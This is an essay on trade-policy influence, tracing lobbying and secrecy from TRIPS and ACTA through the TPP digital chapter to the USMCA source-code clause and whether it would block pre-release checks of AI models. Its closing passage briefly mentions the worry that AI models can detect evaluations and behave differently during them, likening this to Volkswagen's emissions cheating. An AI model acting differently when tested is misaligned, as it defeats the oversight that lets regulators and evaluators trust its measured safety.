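Washington was also threatening sanctions. Since 1984, US law had let the government restrict imports from countries that gave American intellectual property too little protection. In October 1988 it put $39 million of extra tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines. The following year it placed five of the ten developing countries leading the resistance on its watch lists. Sell argues that by then these countries were choosing between a multilateral agreement and continued pressure from the United States alone. Many hoped a multilateral system would restrain American sanctions.

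Developing countries did win some points. According to Correa, they and New Zealand kept out a rule that would have given drug companies exclusive rights over their test data. They also proposed an article allowing states to adopt measures to protect public health, but developed countries greatly weakened it by adding the words "provided that such measures are consistent with the provisions of this Agreement". Developing countries were also at a disadvantage in expertise, and a junior diplomat might face the head of the US Copyright Office.

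Some of the negotiators remember a more balanced process. *The Making of the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Taubman, 2015) collects their personal accounts, which describe shifting alliances between developed and developing countries. *How Dialogue of the Deaf Produced a Sound Tool for Policy Making* (2015), a review of the book in IP-Watch, stresses how much officials on all sides had to learn and concede, and presents this as evidence against any corporate "Grand Plan". These accounts are a useful corrective to the story that a dozen executives wrote international law, although negotiators have their own reasons to remember the outcome as their work.

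The bargain over textiles and farm goods explains why reluctant governments signed, but it explains much less about why the United States asked for patents on medicines and copyright on software. Correa attributes the result more to coercion than to negotiation, and also believes there would have been no TRIPS without the pharmaceutical lobby. These explanations are compatible because companies shaped the demand and American market power got it accepted.

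Lobbying had its limits, even for causes the US government favoured. Pfizer also led the campaign for investment rules in the same trade round, but Sell reports that the campaign's backers were disappointed with the result.

Drahos and Braithwaite say that a small group captured the American trade agenda. Sell thinks this is too simple, because the government was not a passive tool. Film, music and publishing companies preferred bilateral sanctions, and USTR had to talk them into a multilateral agreement at meetings that participants remembered as "testy". Whether this was capture depends largely on whose interests count. TRIPS moved money from consumers in developing countries to companies in rich ones, so an American official could have thought it good for the United States and still have agreed to something that was bad for most of the world. The evidence that industry influenced USTR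 is strong, but showing that it captured USTR would also require evidence that Americans lost out, and economists and lawyers disagreed about whether they did.

### Who read the ACTA draft

ACTA returned to counterfeit goods, the subject Europe had originally wanted to discuss. The United States, the European Union, Japan and a few others began negotiating in June 2008, outside the WTO and the World Intellectual Property Organization, where developing countries could have resisted. The agreement also covered online copyright infringement, so it mattered to internet companies and their users.

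The governments negotiating ACTA agreed to keep their exchanges confidential, and USTR told a court that those governments had directed that the documents be classified. Love (2009), in *ACTA still “secret in the interest of national defense or foreign policy”*, reported that USTR had refused to release four proposals already circulated to every government in the talks. When digital rights groups sued for background papers, USTR released 159 pages and withheld more than 1,300, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), one of the plaintiffs.

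Meanwhile, USTR was showing its proposed internet section to people outside the government. When the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (2009) asked for their names, USTR at first refused, saying their release would harm national security. It handed them over four weeks after a formal request under the Freedom of Information Act. Of the 42 people named, ten were cleared advisors, including representatives of the film and recording industries, and 32 had signed non-disclosure agreements.

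Those 32 included people from Google, eBay, Intel, Dell, Verizon, News Corporation, Sony Pictures and Time Warner. Three worked for Public Knowledge and one for the Center for Democracy and Technology, both public interest groups. Knowledge Ecology International complained that USTR had consulted no academic experts.

The people USTR left off the list mostly had no commercial stake, but the list did not favour a single industry. Copyright owners wanted internet companies to do more against piracy, while internet companies did not want to be liable for what their users did. USTR said it had consulted people beyond its cleared advisors to hear a broader range of views.

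Access also varied in quality. Sherwin Siy of Public Knowledge said his group had about an hour with the draft in a room at USTR, could not take copies, and was told not to discuss the substance. A few weeks later, USTR showed a group of readers a revised version. Siy found it slightly better in some places and slightly worse in others, with some of the most troubling parts unresolved. His account does not identify whose comments led to the changes, and the other readers had promised to keep quiet.

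### Leaks, and a weaker text

The public learned about ACTA mainly from leaks. Knowledge Ecology International posted a list of seven leaked papers, including European proposals on border measures, and noted that the US government had refused on national security grounds to release them. Several governments claimed to favour publishing the text but said that unnamed others objected. *New ACTA Leak* (Geist, 2010) reported on a Dutch memo that named the United States, South Korea, Singapore and Denmark as opponents of release. The negotiators published a draft two months later, in April 2010.

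Internet companies had feared that they would have to cut off customers who infringed copyright, and perhaps be liable for what those customers did. The internet section of the October draft was much weaker and far less specific, and committed governments only to taking effective action against infringement.

The leaks probably contributed to this, since they brought criticism that negotiators would otherwise not have faced. But internet companies had been reading and commenting on American proposals since August 2009, and the governments disagreed among themselves. The dated drafts and comments that could show how much each of these mattered stayed confidential.

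### Did secrecy skew the text?

Two American legal scholars argue that secrecy combined with selective access produces worse law. Kaminski (2014), in *The Capture of International Intellectual Property Law Through the U.S. Trade Regime*, finds that the intellectual property rules in recent US trade agreements differ "subtly but significantly" from American law, and attributes the differences to capture rather than deliberate government choices. *Capture, Sunlight, and the TPP Leak* (IP-Watch, 2013) likewise blames one-sided advice from the industry committee on intellectual property.

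Kaminski uses the kind of benchmark that Carpenter proposed, law that a legislature has already passed. The comparison also bears on ACTA, because USTR said that it had modelled its approach on the enforcement provisions of recent US trade agreements. Any bias in those agreements could therefore have carried over into the ACTA draft without further lobbying. However, the differences alone do not prove capture, because a treaty can also depart from domestic law when negotiators have simplified a rule or conceded a point in exchange for another.

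Levine (2012), in *Bring in the Nerds*, focuses more on missing expertise, and compares ACTA with the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that Congress debated in public in 2011. One provision would have removed some infringing websites from the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Members of the committee admitted that they did not understand the technology. Because internet engineers, including some of the network's founders, had the bill's text, they could write to warn that it could fragment the system and create security problems. The bill's sponsor then said he would remove the provision.

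Nobody outside the group allowed to see the draft could have done the same for ACTA. People at Google and Intel read it, but they had to keep it confidential and consider their employers' interests. Levine proposes that the government release negotiating information whenever an independent expert would find it useful, unless the government can show that doing so would likely harm national security.

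The comparison is a good argument for publishing drafts, though it includes no technical error in ACTA that publication would have prevented. Powerful companies also opposed the piracy bill, so the engineers were not its only obstacle.

### The vote in Strasbourg and the cost to ACTA's sponsors

Eight governments signed ACTA in October 2011, and the European Union and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012. Large protests spread across Europe within weeks. The European Commission insisted that ACTA would not change EU law and asked the EU's Court of Justice for an opinion. The European Parliament rejected the treaty on 4 July 2012 without waiting for that opinion, by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. It was the first time the Parliament had used its power under the Lisbon Treaty to reject a trade agreement.

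Opponents objected mainly to what the text might permit. It required criminal penalties for infringement on a commercial scale but defined "commercial scale" loosely. It also encouraged cooperation between internet companies and copyright owners, which critics feared would lead to private policing of internet users. David Martin, the member of the Parliament responsible for the treaty, concluded that the threat to civil liberties outweighed its benefits. The Parliament had objected to the secrecy earlier, demanding access to the documents in March 2010.

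It is hard to say how many of the 478 votes against ACTA were due to secrecy. The protests came shortly after the American campaign against the piracy bill, which had made people alert to similar laws. The European Parliament might have rejected the treaty over its vague clause on criminal penalties even if the public had seen every draft.

Secrecy made the treaty harder to defend. Some critics in 2012 were still attacking provisions that negotiators had dropped in 2010, and officials who had spent years refusing to show the text were poorly placed to correct them. Levine's *WikiLeaks and the Control of Public Debate* concludes from a later leak that governments that keep a text secret for too long let its opponents decide when the public sees it.

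The film studios and record companies that backed ACTA had seen the draft early, and in November 2009 the head of the Motion Picture Association of America wrote to the Senate in support of a "sound and comprehensive" agreement. They ended up with a weaker text that the European Union would not ratify. Their access had helped them comment on the wording but did not persuade the people who could vote the treaty down.

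TRIPS was also negotiated partly in small closed meetings, but it was still adopted, probably because countries had more to lose by rejecting it. A country that rejected TRIPS would have stayed outside the WTO, given up the gains on textiles and farm goods, and remained exposed to American sanctions. The European Parliament could reject ACTA without losing anything else.

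## The digital chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership

Internet companies spent the ACTA talks on the defensive, because film studios and record labels wanted them to police copyright and USTR generally agreed with the studios. The companies' position was much stronger four years after the first governments signed ACTA. In October 2015 the United States and eleven other Pacific countries concluded the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement with a chapter on electronic commerce. The chapter stopped governments from blocking most transfers of data abroad and from making companies keep their computers in the country, and it limited when governments could demand software source code.

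Officials called this policy "digital trade". *The International Trade Regime and the Quest for Free Digital Trade* (2019) notes that people often define the term loosely, usually to cover trade that the internet makes possible. The label matters because once officials regard moving data as trade, any law that restricts it looks like a trade barrier.

### Li's study of USTR

Wendy Li, a sociologist who worked at USTR as a special assistant from 2015 to 2017, wrote the most detailed account of how officials came to think this way. She scheduled meetings for the general counsel, which is how she got to know the lobbyists who wanted them. According to David Dayen's article about the study in The American Prospect, she interviewed 33 trade professionals, did six months of fieldwork in Washington, and used freedom-of-information requests to obtain correspondence between officials and lobbyists.

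Her old job probably got her interviews that an outsider would have struggled to get, and the lobbyists, who remained anonymous, were frank. But a lobbyist describing a successful campaign has the same reason to exaggerate as Edmund Pratt had after TRIPS. The correspondence is better evidence because it is dated and nobody wrote it for a researcher.

The "third face of power" in the study's title is an idea that political theorists usually credit to Steven Lukes. The first face is the power to win an open dispute, the second is the power to decide which disputes take place, and the third is the power to shape what others take for granted, so that no dispute arises. Li compares the three to the winner of a game, the referee, and the field and rulebook that all the players accept.

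Suppose a country requires private hospitals to store patient records within its borders. A health official might see a privacy law, perhaps a clumsy one, while a trade official who thinks of data storage as an export sees a ban on foreign suppliers. Nobody needs to lobby the trade official about hospitals, because classifying the problem this way already leads to the objection.

Li argues that USTR officials came to treat the technology industry's aims as the national interest. At the start of the Obama administration they had no agenda for data, and were even pursuing policies that would contradict the agenda they later adopted. Lobbyists changed their view "not through coercion or overt corruption", she writes, but by working their way into officials' networks and widening the prevailing idea of the public interest until it included their own interests.

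### From copyright to data flows

The Internet Association, a lobby group led by Amazon, Facebook and Google, opened in 2012. The internet companies also joined two older groups, the Coalition of Services Industries and the Information Technology Industry Council, which meant their demands could reach USTR through people its negotiators had dealt with for years.

Much of the contact was casual. One lobbyist, a former Commerce Department official whom the study calls Chris, told Li about lunches and coffees where half the conversation was "about our kids". A negotiator called Mike said he spent a lot of time learning companies' business models and explaining them to colleagues. Another negotiator, Ben, described meetings where USTR updated industry associations on the talks and companies asked whether negotiators were addressing their concerns. He said the companies were not handing over draft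 text because the talks had not reached that stage.

Comparing drafts alone would miss the influence Ben describes, because the companies had helped decide what the problems were before a draft existed. The account also supports the idea that outsiders have most influence early on, though it is only one negotiator's description of some meetings.

Inside USTR, the issue moved from the intellectual property staff to the services staff. Intellectual property negotiators ask whether a website should be liable when a user uploads a pirated film, so to them Google looks like an accessory to piracy. Services negotiators ask whether a foreign rule keeps an American supplier out of a market, so to them Google looks like an exporter. They already objected when countries made foreign suppliers open a local office, and a rule requiring local servers seemed similar. Li calls this extending an existing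 schema, a shared way of classifying things, to a new case.

She gives the example of Jonathan McHale, a USTR official who spoke at a Brookings Institution event in 2013. McHale sounded ambivalent about how to handle data, while the lobbyists on the panel insisted that officials should treat any barrier to it like a tariff. McHale later came to agree with them and, by the time Dayen wrote in 2023, was a vice-president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group. The job doesn't show why McHale changed position, since a trade group would naturally hire someone who agreed with it. But the sequence suggests that USTR did not simply start out with the companies' view.

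Software companies also came to want the rules that internet platforms wanted. They had shared the studios' worries about piracy, but their position changed as they moved their products to cloud services. Robert Holleyman, who had run the Business Software Alliance, became deputy US Trade Representative in Obama's second term.

Near the end of that term, Holleyman set up a Digital Trade Working Group, which began with a meeting for industry at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. It brought companies together with career civil servants, who would stay on after the President's appointees left. After Donald Trump, a harsh critic of the TPP, took office, one lobbyist told Li that the career staff had kept the policy going because "the top politicals have not focused on it as a major area".

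The group also asked the US International Trade Commission (USITC), which negotiators rely on for economic research, to study digital trade for another two years. Companies supplied much of the data, such as estimates of the value of social media and search engine traffic. USITC then raised its projection of how much digital trade would add to economic growth, and industry groups cited the new findings to negotiators.

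USITC may have had little choice, since often only the companies had the numbers. A more basic problem is that this sort of research estimates only what a data law costs exporters, which is reasonable to estimate, and omits what the law is worth to the people whose data it protects. USITC's assessment of the TPP, for example, counted a right to move data "across borders unimpeded" among three changes that would significantly cut costs for American service exporters.

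The working group started after governments had settled the TPP text, so neither it nor the research it requested could have influenced that text. They do help explain why the policy outlived the agreement.

### The three articles

Article 14.11 requires each country to let companies move information, including personal information, across its borders when this is part of their business. Article 14.13 bars a country from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities on its territory as a condition of doing business there. Governments may depart from either rule to achieve "a legitimate public policy objective". Open Rights Group's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership* reproduces the conditions for restricting data flows, under which a measure must not discriminate arbitrarily, serve as a disguised restriction on trade, or restrict transfers more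 than the objective requires.

The government could therefore defend its hospital law as a privacy measure. But if another TPP country brought a case, the government might have to persuade a panel of trade arbitrators that a milder rule, such as compulsory encryption, would not protect patients as well.

The chapter also doesn't apply to government procurement or to data that governments hold. Public Citizen's *TPP Ecommerce Chapter Analysis* found that this made it narrower than public discussion had suggested. Countries could list laws and sectors to exempt, and the drafters added general exceptions from the WTO's services agreement. These exceptions, reproduced in World Trade Institute's *Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016), cover public order, health and the enforcement of domestic laws, including privacy laws.

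Article 14.17 bars a country from requiring access to source code owned by someone from another TPP country as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The clause covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. Covington's *TPP Holds Major Potential for Digital Services and Commerce* (2015), a law firm's analysis, lists two further limits. A buyer can still negotiate a contract that includes the code, and a government can still order a company to change its code to comply with the law. So a regulator could order the maker of a phone app to fix a fault, but could not require the code as a condition of sale. According to USTR, no earlier US trade agreement had included such a commitment. The equivalent clause in the later US agreement with Mexico and Canada also covers algorithms.

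The wording on privacy is looser. According to the *Chapter Summary* (2016) from DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, countries must adopt a legal framework to protect the personal information of people who use electronic commerce. But each country chooses its own approach, and can comply with laws that only enforce companies' voluntary promises.

The United States is not bound by the e-commerce chapter because President Trump withdrew from the TPP in January 2017. The remaining eleven countries adopted most of the agreement as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership. The chapter has been in force there since 2018, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Modernizing Digital Trade*.

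### What industry advisors got and what USTR refused

ITAC 8, the committee of cleared advisors that then covered digital trade, published its closing report on the agreement, *The Trans-Pacific Partnership Trade Agreement*, on 3 December 2015. The report sets out the committee's negotiating priorities and goes through the agreement chapter by chapter. The table compares the committee's main digital requests with the result.

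| What ITAC 8 wanted | What the TPP provides | Where it fell short of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement of data and no local storage rules | Binding commitments on both | Financial services are left out, and existing rules in Malaysia and Vietnam are safe from dispute proceedings for two years |
| No demands for source code as a condition of market access, investment or regulatory approval | The source code clause | The clause covers only mass-market software |
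| No duties on digital products, and equal treatment with physical ones | No customs duties on electronic transmissions, and no discrimination against foreign digital products | No complaint in the report |
| Freer trade in products with encryption | Governments may not make suppliers hand over keys or use a particular cipher | Exceptions for government networks, financial supervision and law enforcement |
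| Limits on internet providers' copyright liability, in line with US law | Legal protection for providers in appropriate circumstances | No complaint in the report |
| Stronger protection for trade secrets | Criminal penalties for theft, a first in a trade agreement | Countries may limit when the penalties apply |

The committee concluded that the agreement "meets our objectives" and endorsed it. The aims listed in the committee's report closely match the agreement's text, but the report came two months after governments had settled that text. It shows that the advisors and USTR wanted similar things, but not who wanted them first.

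Banks and insurers wanted the same ban on local storage rules as other industries, and ITAC 8 said it was "disappointed" that they did not get it. In *The Trans-Pacific Partnership Trade Agreement (TPP)* (2015), ITAC 10, which advised on services and finance, complained that USTR had largely reused wording from the US–Korea agreement that had already let financial companies down. It argued that the usual exception for financial stability would have met any genuine regulatory concern. It also quoted a House of Representatives committee report that told negotiators to seek equal protection for all sectors, including financial services.

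USTR turned down two of its own advisory committees and a House committee on this point. The usual explanation is that the Treasury and the bank regulators objected. They had struggled to get records from abroad during the 2008 financial crisis and wanted to keep the power to require local copies. Industry seems to have lost where another part of the government had its own reason to object. No equally powerful agency was defending a future American privacy law, so the broader data rules met less resistance.

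The membership of ITAC 8 also complicates any simple account of the advisory system. Verizon chaired the committee, Cisco was vice-chair, and the other members included AT&T, Intel and the machinery maker Caterpillar. Amazon, Facebook and Google, which led the Internet Association, had no representative on it. The internet companies probably made their case through other channels, as Li's study suggests, and telecoms and hardware companies probably wanted the same rules for their own reasons.

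### The dispute over secrecy

The TPP governments agreed to keep their drafts confidential until four years after the agreement took effect, and USTR classified the text. In 2012 Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate's trade subcommittee, complained that his staff could not see the American proposals even with security clearance, while companies such as Halliburton and Comcast had access. By 2015 members of Congress could read the draft in a secure room in the Capitol but could not take their notes away.

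The public depended on leaks to see drafts of the agreement. Campaigners published a draft of the investment chapter in 2012, and WikiLeaks published drafts of the intellectual property chapter in 2013 and 2014. The e-commerce chapter got much less exposure. USTR's *Summary of the Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement* (2015) appeared on 4 October, the day ministers announced the deal, but the full text followed only a month later. A law Congress had passed that summer required USTR to publish the text at least 60 days before signature. People could then read the agreement but had little chance of changing it.

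*Big Tech's Big Con* (2023), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, argues that officials have for decades used secret talks to serve big corporations at the expense of workers, consumers and small businesses. Ron Kirk, then the US Trade Representative, defended confidentiality in a 2012 interview, saying it preserved American negotiating strength and encouraged other governments to discuss issues they might otherwise avoid. He pointed out that governments had published the draft of a proposed free trade area for the Americas and then failed to reach an agreement. The example is weak because those talks also suffered from a long dispute between the United States and Brazil over farm subsidies and other issues.

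The general argument is better than the example. Negotiators put a trade package together piece by piece. Japan might, for example, offer to let in more foreign rice if the United States cut its tariffs on car parts. If newspapers reported the offer before the Americans answered, Japanese farmers would know what they stood to lose before anyone could say what Japan would gain. The farmers might then block the offer before there was a full deal to judge. Negotiators who expect this will stop making tentative offers and read out prepared statements instead.

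This is a good reason to protect offers that governments are still exploring, but a weaker reason to hide a proposed rule on source code that would apply for years. In 2015 the European Commission began publishing many of its own proposals in its trade talks with the United States, while keeping the joint drafts confidential. Governments can therefore publish their proposals without revealing which compromises they would accept.

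The argument is also hard to reconcile with the system of cleared advisors. Its premise is that organised interests will wreck a compromise if they see it too soon, yet most of the advisors who see American proposals represent organised interests.

Even so, publishing the drafts might have changed less than the critics of secrecy hoped. Most of the persuasion Li describes took place in briefings, at public events and over lunch, some of it before there was any text to publish.

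### Persuaded, or already convinced?

The main alternative to Li's account is that officials supported open data flows because they thought this was good policy. The policy is defensible, since local storage rules make a small company pay for servers in every country where it has customers and can make it easier for a government to censor or spy on its citizens. The Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* (2024) says that Biden's predecessors had championed a market-oriented digital policy for decades.

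The dates give this view some support. The US agreement with Central America, signed in 2004, already affirmed the importance of "working to maintain cross-border flows of information" (International Trade Administration, 2023). The Korea agreement, signed in 2007, also contained a soft commitment on data flows. USTR's public outline of the TPP from November 2011 listed information flows as a subject under discussion, almost a year before the Internet Association opened. Li's claim that officials began with no agenda for data therefore looks too strong. Individual companies were lobbying before 2012, so early industry influence remains possible, but the association cannot have introduced data flows into the talks.

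The TPP turned what had been a hope in the 2004 agreement into an obligation that other governments could enforce. The companies campaigned for that change, and Li's emails show officials picking up lobbyists' talking points. This is good evidence that industry influenced how firmly USTR pursued data flows and how it described them. The evidence about the TPP's wording is less direct, because the emails in which lobbyists and negotiators explicitly exchanged suggestions on a draft concern the later agreement with Mexico and Canada.

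The writer Cory Doctorow accepts much of Li's account but thinks it divides the industries too neatly. *How tech does regulatory capture*, a post on his blog Pluralistic, points out that studios and technology companies both supported some parts of the TPP, such as bans on breaking the digital locks on films and e-books. Doctorow also thinks Li should have said more about mergers, because hundreds of rival technology companies could not agree on what to lobby for, whereas a few giants could. And many of the demands were ones that businesses in general would make. The complaint from the banks and insurers, who wanted the data rules to cover them too, supports this point.

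The idea of the third face raises a harder problem. Li treats the appearance of consensus as a hallmark of capture, but one would also expect consensus if the companies simply had the better argument. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether officials seriously considered the alternatives and what would have changed their minds. McHale's early ambivalence and the move between offices are useful evidence on this, but they come from one agency. There is also no comparison case where industry made the same effort and failed, though banking might have provided one.

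USTR could side with technology companies without having been captured by them, because part of its job is to win export markets. Burcu Kilic, a critic of its digital policy, says the agency protected these companies under the banner of a "free and open Internet", but she also says it has long promoted American industries abroad, from farming to pharmaceuticals.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the evidence is strongest on what industry did and weakest on harm to the public interest. In 2015 the United States had no general privacy law for the data articles to override, so any harm to Americans lay mostly in limits on laws that Congress might want later. Dayen sees this as the danger, because negotiators were fixing international rules before the country had decided how to regulate its technology companies. Industry groups disagree, and Dayen notes that Christine Bliss, president of the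 Coalition of Services Industries, denied that a similar chapter in a later Pacific proposal would hamper Congress in passing such laws. The disagreement depends largely on how a trade panel would interpret words such as "legitimate" and "required".

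## Source code and algorithm secrecy in the USMCA

President Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP in 2017, but his officials kept most of its digital rules when they renegotiated the North American Free Trade Agreement. The replacement, the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect in July 2020. Its source code clause, Article 19.16, is the clearest link between trade drafting and AI oversight because it limits when a government can demand to see how software works. Governments may need that access to check AI models before their release.

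### The rule and its exception

Article 19.16 of the USMCA's digital chapter bars the three governments from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" a company's source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The chapter, which the US Commerce Department publishes as *Digital Trade* (2023), defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result.

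An exception lets regulators and courts order a company to preserve its source code and hand it over for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", as long as they guard against unauthorised disclosure. A footnote adds that handing over the code should not harm its status as a trade secret.

If rejected job applicants in Canada complained that an American company's ranking software discriminated against them, a Canadian regulator could open a case and demand the source code. But Canada would probably breach Article 19.16 if it required every foreign developer of such software to file its code before the first sale.

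The clause has limits that are often left out of public debate. The digital chapter doesn't apply to government procurement, so a ministry buying an AI system can insist on seeing the code. Companies cannot sue under the clause themselves and must persuade their own government to bring a complaint.

Most importantly, the clause protects only code owned by a person or company from another member country, so a US regulator could demand an American AI developer's code without breaching the clause. A US law that applied to every developer would also cover Canadian ones such as Cohere, and Canada could then complain. An American company might also try to gain protection by transferring its code to a Canadian subsidiary. But most of the leading AI developers in North America are American, so in practice the clause restricts Canada and Mexico more than the United States.

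### What changed after the TPP

| Point | TPP Article 14.17 | USMCA Article 19.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Source code | Source code and any algorithm expressed in it |
| Software covered | Mass-market software | All software |
| Software for critical infrastructure | Outside the clause | Inside the clause |
| Commercial contracts that include code | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
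| Orders to change code so that it complies with the law | Expressly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Access for regulators and courts | No express exception | Allowed for a specific investigation, inspection or similar step |

The most important change for AI is probably the extension from mass-market software to all software. The USMCA clause protects a powerful model that a developer licenses to a few banks under individual contracts, or one that helps run a power grid, while the TPP clause arguably would not protect either.

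There was also a practical reason to drop the TPP's limits. *Cybersecurity and the TPP*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, predicted "endless disputes" over the critical infrastructure exclusion because nearly all mass-market software runs on some computers in critical infrastructure.

Critics disagree about which version is worse. In its *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025), the consumer group Public Citizen argues that the USMCA is stricter because it allows access only for specific investigations and removes the power to order changes to code. The USMCA does drop the express permission to order changes. But Article 19.16 only forbids governments from demanding access, so a regulator that found a dangerous fault by testing a product could probably still order the company to fix it.

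In *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, a brief from Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out that the TPP text lets governments require changes to code but not access to it. The USMCA is better for regulators on that point. It covers more software and defines how regulators can get access to code.

### Who asked for the wording

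The most clearly dated evidence about the dropped limits is a December 2015 report on the TPP by ITAC 8, a government advisory committee. The report shows that the committee had wanted a broader ban than the mass-market clause it got. Industry had therefore put its request on record well before the Trump administration negotiated the USMCA, which has no mass-market limit.

The emails Wendy Li obtained from the USMCA talks are more direct evidence, because they show industry commenting on wording while officials could still change it. But showing that a lobbyist supplied a particular phrase, such as the one about algorithms, would require comparing the emails with dated drafts of Article 19.16.

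The digital trade committee's closing report on the USMCA can't settle that question because it records advisors' views on a nearly finished text.

USTR also had its own reason to want a strong clause. Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission Fact Finding Investigation* notes that some countries required access to source code as a condition of doing business, and that USTR had identified this as part of the wider problem of forced technology transfer in China. An official worried about China would have wanted broad wording even without lobbying. Most likely, the companies and the agency wanted the same thing and the companies helped with the drafting. That would be influence over the text, but it would not prove capture.

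Canada and Mexico were not the main targets of the USMCA's digital chapter. Joseph Whitlock of BSA, the software industry's trade association, said in November 2018 that the digital provisions largely reflected current practice in all three countries. *Tech groups* (Curi 2018) reported that industry and analysts thought the chapter was designed to deal with future barriers. The source code clause might now block measures such as checks on AI models before release.

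### A pre-release check, step by step

Suppose a Canadian law bars the release of any advanced AI model until a national safety regulator has examined its source code and weights. An American developer objects, and the United States brings a complaint under the USMCA. The panel would have to decide what Article 19.16 covers, whether the exception for regulators applies and, if not, whether one of the agreement's wider exceptions permits the law.

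The code that runs an AI model is source code on any reading of Article 19.16, but it is less clear whether the article covers the code that trained the model. The article stops a government from demanding source code as a condition of selling "that software" or products containing it, and a finished model does not contain the program that trained it. Canada could therefore argue that training code falls outside the article. The United States would reply that this reading would expose some of the developer's most valuable software.

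Model weights are even harder to classify. They are numbers learned in training rather than instructions someone writes, and developers normally store them separately from the source code. On a literal reading of the terms, they are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in source code.

Jones and colleagues think a panel could read the terms more broadly. Trade agreements usually leave "source code" undefined, in which case interpreters must follow the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and use the term's ordinary meaning, in its context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Computer scientists told Jones and colleagues that the term has no settled definition, and that people often use "code" for machine-learning models too. A panel might then include weights, and perhaps even training data. The clause's purpose also favors a broad reading, since the weights may be the asset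 the developer most wants to protect.

The literal reading seems stronger. The USMCA, unlike many later agreements, defines "algorithm", and its definition requires steps, which a file of weights doesn't contain without the program that uses it. An industry request also supports this reading. In a filing for the agreement's 2026 review, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) asked for a separate promise not to require disclosure of weights. It would have had less reason to ask if Article 19.16 clearly covered them, although lawyers sometimes seek confirmation of rights they think their clients already have.

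| What the regulator asks for | Does Article 19.16 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Code that runs the model | Yes |
| Code that trained the model | Arguable, because the released product does not contain it |
| Weights | Probably not, but a panel could disagree |
| Training data | Probably not, but a panel could disagree |
| Written reports on design and testing | Probably not, since they are not source code |
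| Permission to query the model | Probably not, unless a panel treats the interface as source code |

The last row matters because many safety tests need no access to source code. A tester can ask a model for help with a cyberattack and record its response. Jones and colleagues warn that the USMCA could restrict even these tests, because a panel might count an application programming interface, the connection through which outside software sends requests to a model, as source code. That seems unlikely for a service the developer sells to the public, but they recommend that future agreements rule it out.

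Testing from outside has limits, though. Citing other research, Jones and colleagues write that auditors may need the model's weights, internal calculations, code and documentation, along with the developer's own test results. They think more access makes an assessment more thorough. Canada's regulator might therefore have a good technical reason to demand the code.

The United States would argue that the exception covers only "specific" checks, meaning individual cases. On this view, a law requiring every advanced model to go to the regulator is a general requirement, and if a government could call each routine check an "inspection", the exception would cancel the rule. Public Citizen reads the clause this way. Jones and colleagues cite critics of US agreements who also read it this way and said it left no room for the kind of oversight before release that the EU's AI Act introduced.

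Canada would answer that the clause lists "inspection" and "examination" separately from "investigation". Restaurant inspections and bank examinations don't require suspicion of a crime. Each review under the Canadian law would cover one named model from one developer and end with a decision about that model. On this reading, the word "specific" stops a regulator from collecting code in bulk but allows it to look at particular products.

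Both readings are reasonable, and no ruling settles the matter. Later drafting suggests that the word "specific" is important. The UK–Ukraine digital trade agreement omits it, allowing access "in furtherance of" an investigation, inspection or examination. It also covers official conformity assessment bodies, which check products against set requirements. Jones and colleagues think the agreement's wording allows checks before release. A panel might infer that the USMCA's drafters could have permitted such checks but chose narrower words, although an agreement between two other countries would carry little weight.

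The exception is clearer about who may see the code. It covers regulators and courts, so a law that sent the code to private auditors, university researchers or trade unions would be much more open to challenge under the agreement.

If the check fails the specificity test, Canada could turn to the general exceptions in Article 32.1, which incorporates the same WTO exceptions as the TPP, including those for public order and health. Canada would have to show that its law was necessary and apply it without arbitrary discrimination. In judging necessity, a panel would consider whether a less restrictive measure, such as testing without access to the source code, would achieve the same aim.

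Jones and colleagues quote trade scholars who advise regulators to demand source code only in exceptional cases with a high risk to public morals, public order or health. A model that might help someone make a pathogen is about as strong a case as any. Public Citizen is pessimistic, counting only two successes in 48 attempts to use the equivalent general exceptions at the WTO. That count mixes very different measures, and a check that treated Canadian and American models alike would be easier to defend than one that favoured local firms. Still, the low success rate makes it risky to design a law that depends on these exceptions.

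An annex to the digital chapter, covering a separate article on the liability of online platforms, names a US law against online sex trafficking as a measure necessary to protect public morals. The drafters could therefore be precise when they wanted to be, but the chapter gives no safety or AI law the same assurance.

The security exception in Article 32.2 is a stronger defence. It lets a government apply measures that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, which leaves most of the judgement to that government. Canada could plausibly invoke it for a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. The exception would be much less convincing for software that screens job applicants or sets rents. Invoking it would also be politically damaging, because Canada would be telling its closest ally that it considers an American product a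 security threat, and the United States could retaliate in ways outside the control of any dispute panel.

Canada would therefore have a reasonable chance of defending the law. It could improve its odds by having the regulator open a separate, documented examination of each model, keep the code inside the agency, and request it only where queries and written reports would not be enough. A legislature might willingly accept those restrictions, or it might drop the code requirement on its lawyers' advice, even if the United States had not complained.

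### Critics and defenders

Public Citizen's main objection is that regulators need to see code before harm occurs. They may find it hard to justify an investigation when the evidence for one is in code they haven't seen. Public Citizen's examples include faulty medical devices, biased hiring tools and Volkswagen's emissions software, which made millions of cars appear cleaner in tests than they were on the road. It compares the clause to letting companies sell drugs without approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

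The Volkswagen comparison goes too far, since governments can still require safety tests before a sale, and the USMCA would probably not have protected a German company's code. But the example does show a weakness of testing from outside, because the software detected the test and behaved differently during it. AI evaluators have a similar worry about models that can tell when they are being tested, so the argument for looking inside may be stronger for AI than for cars.

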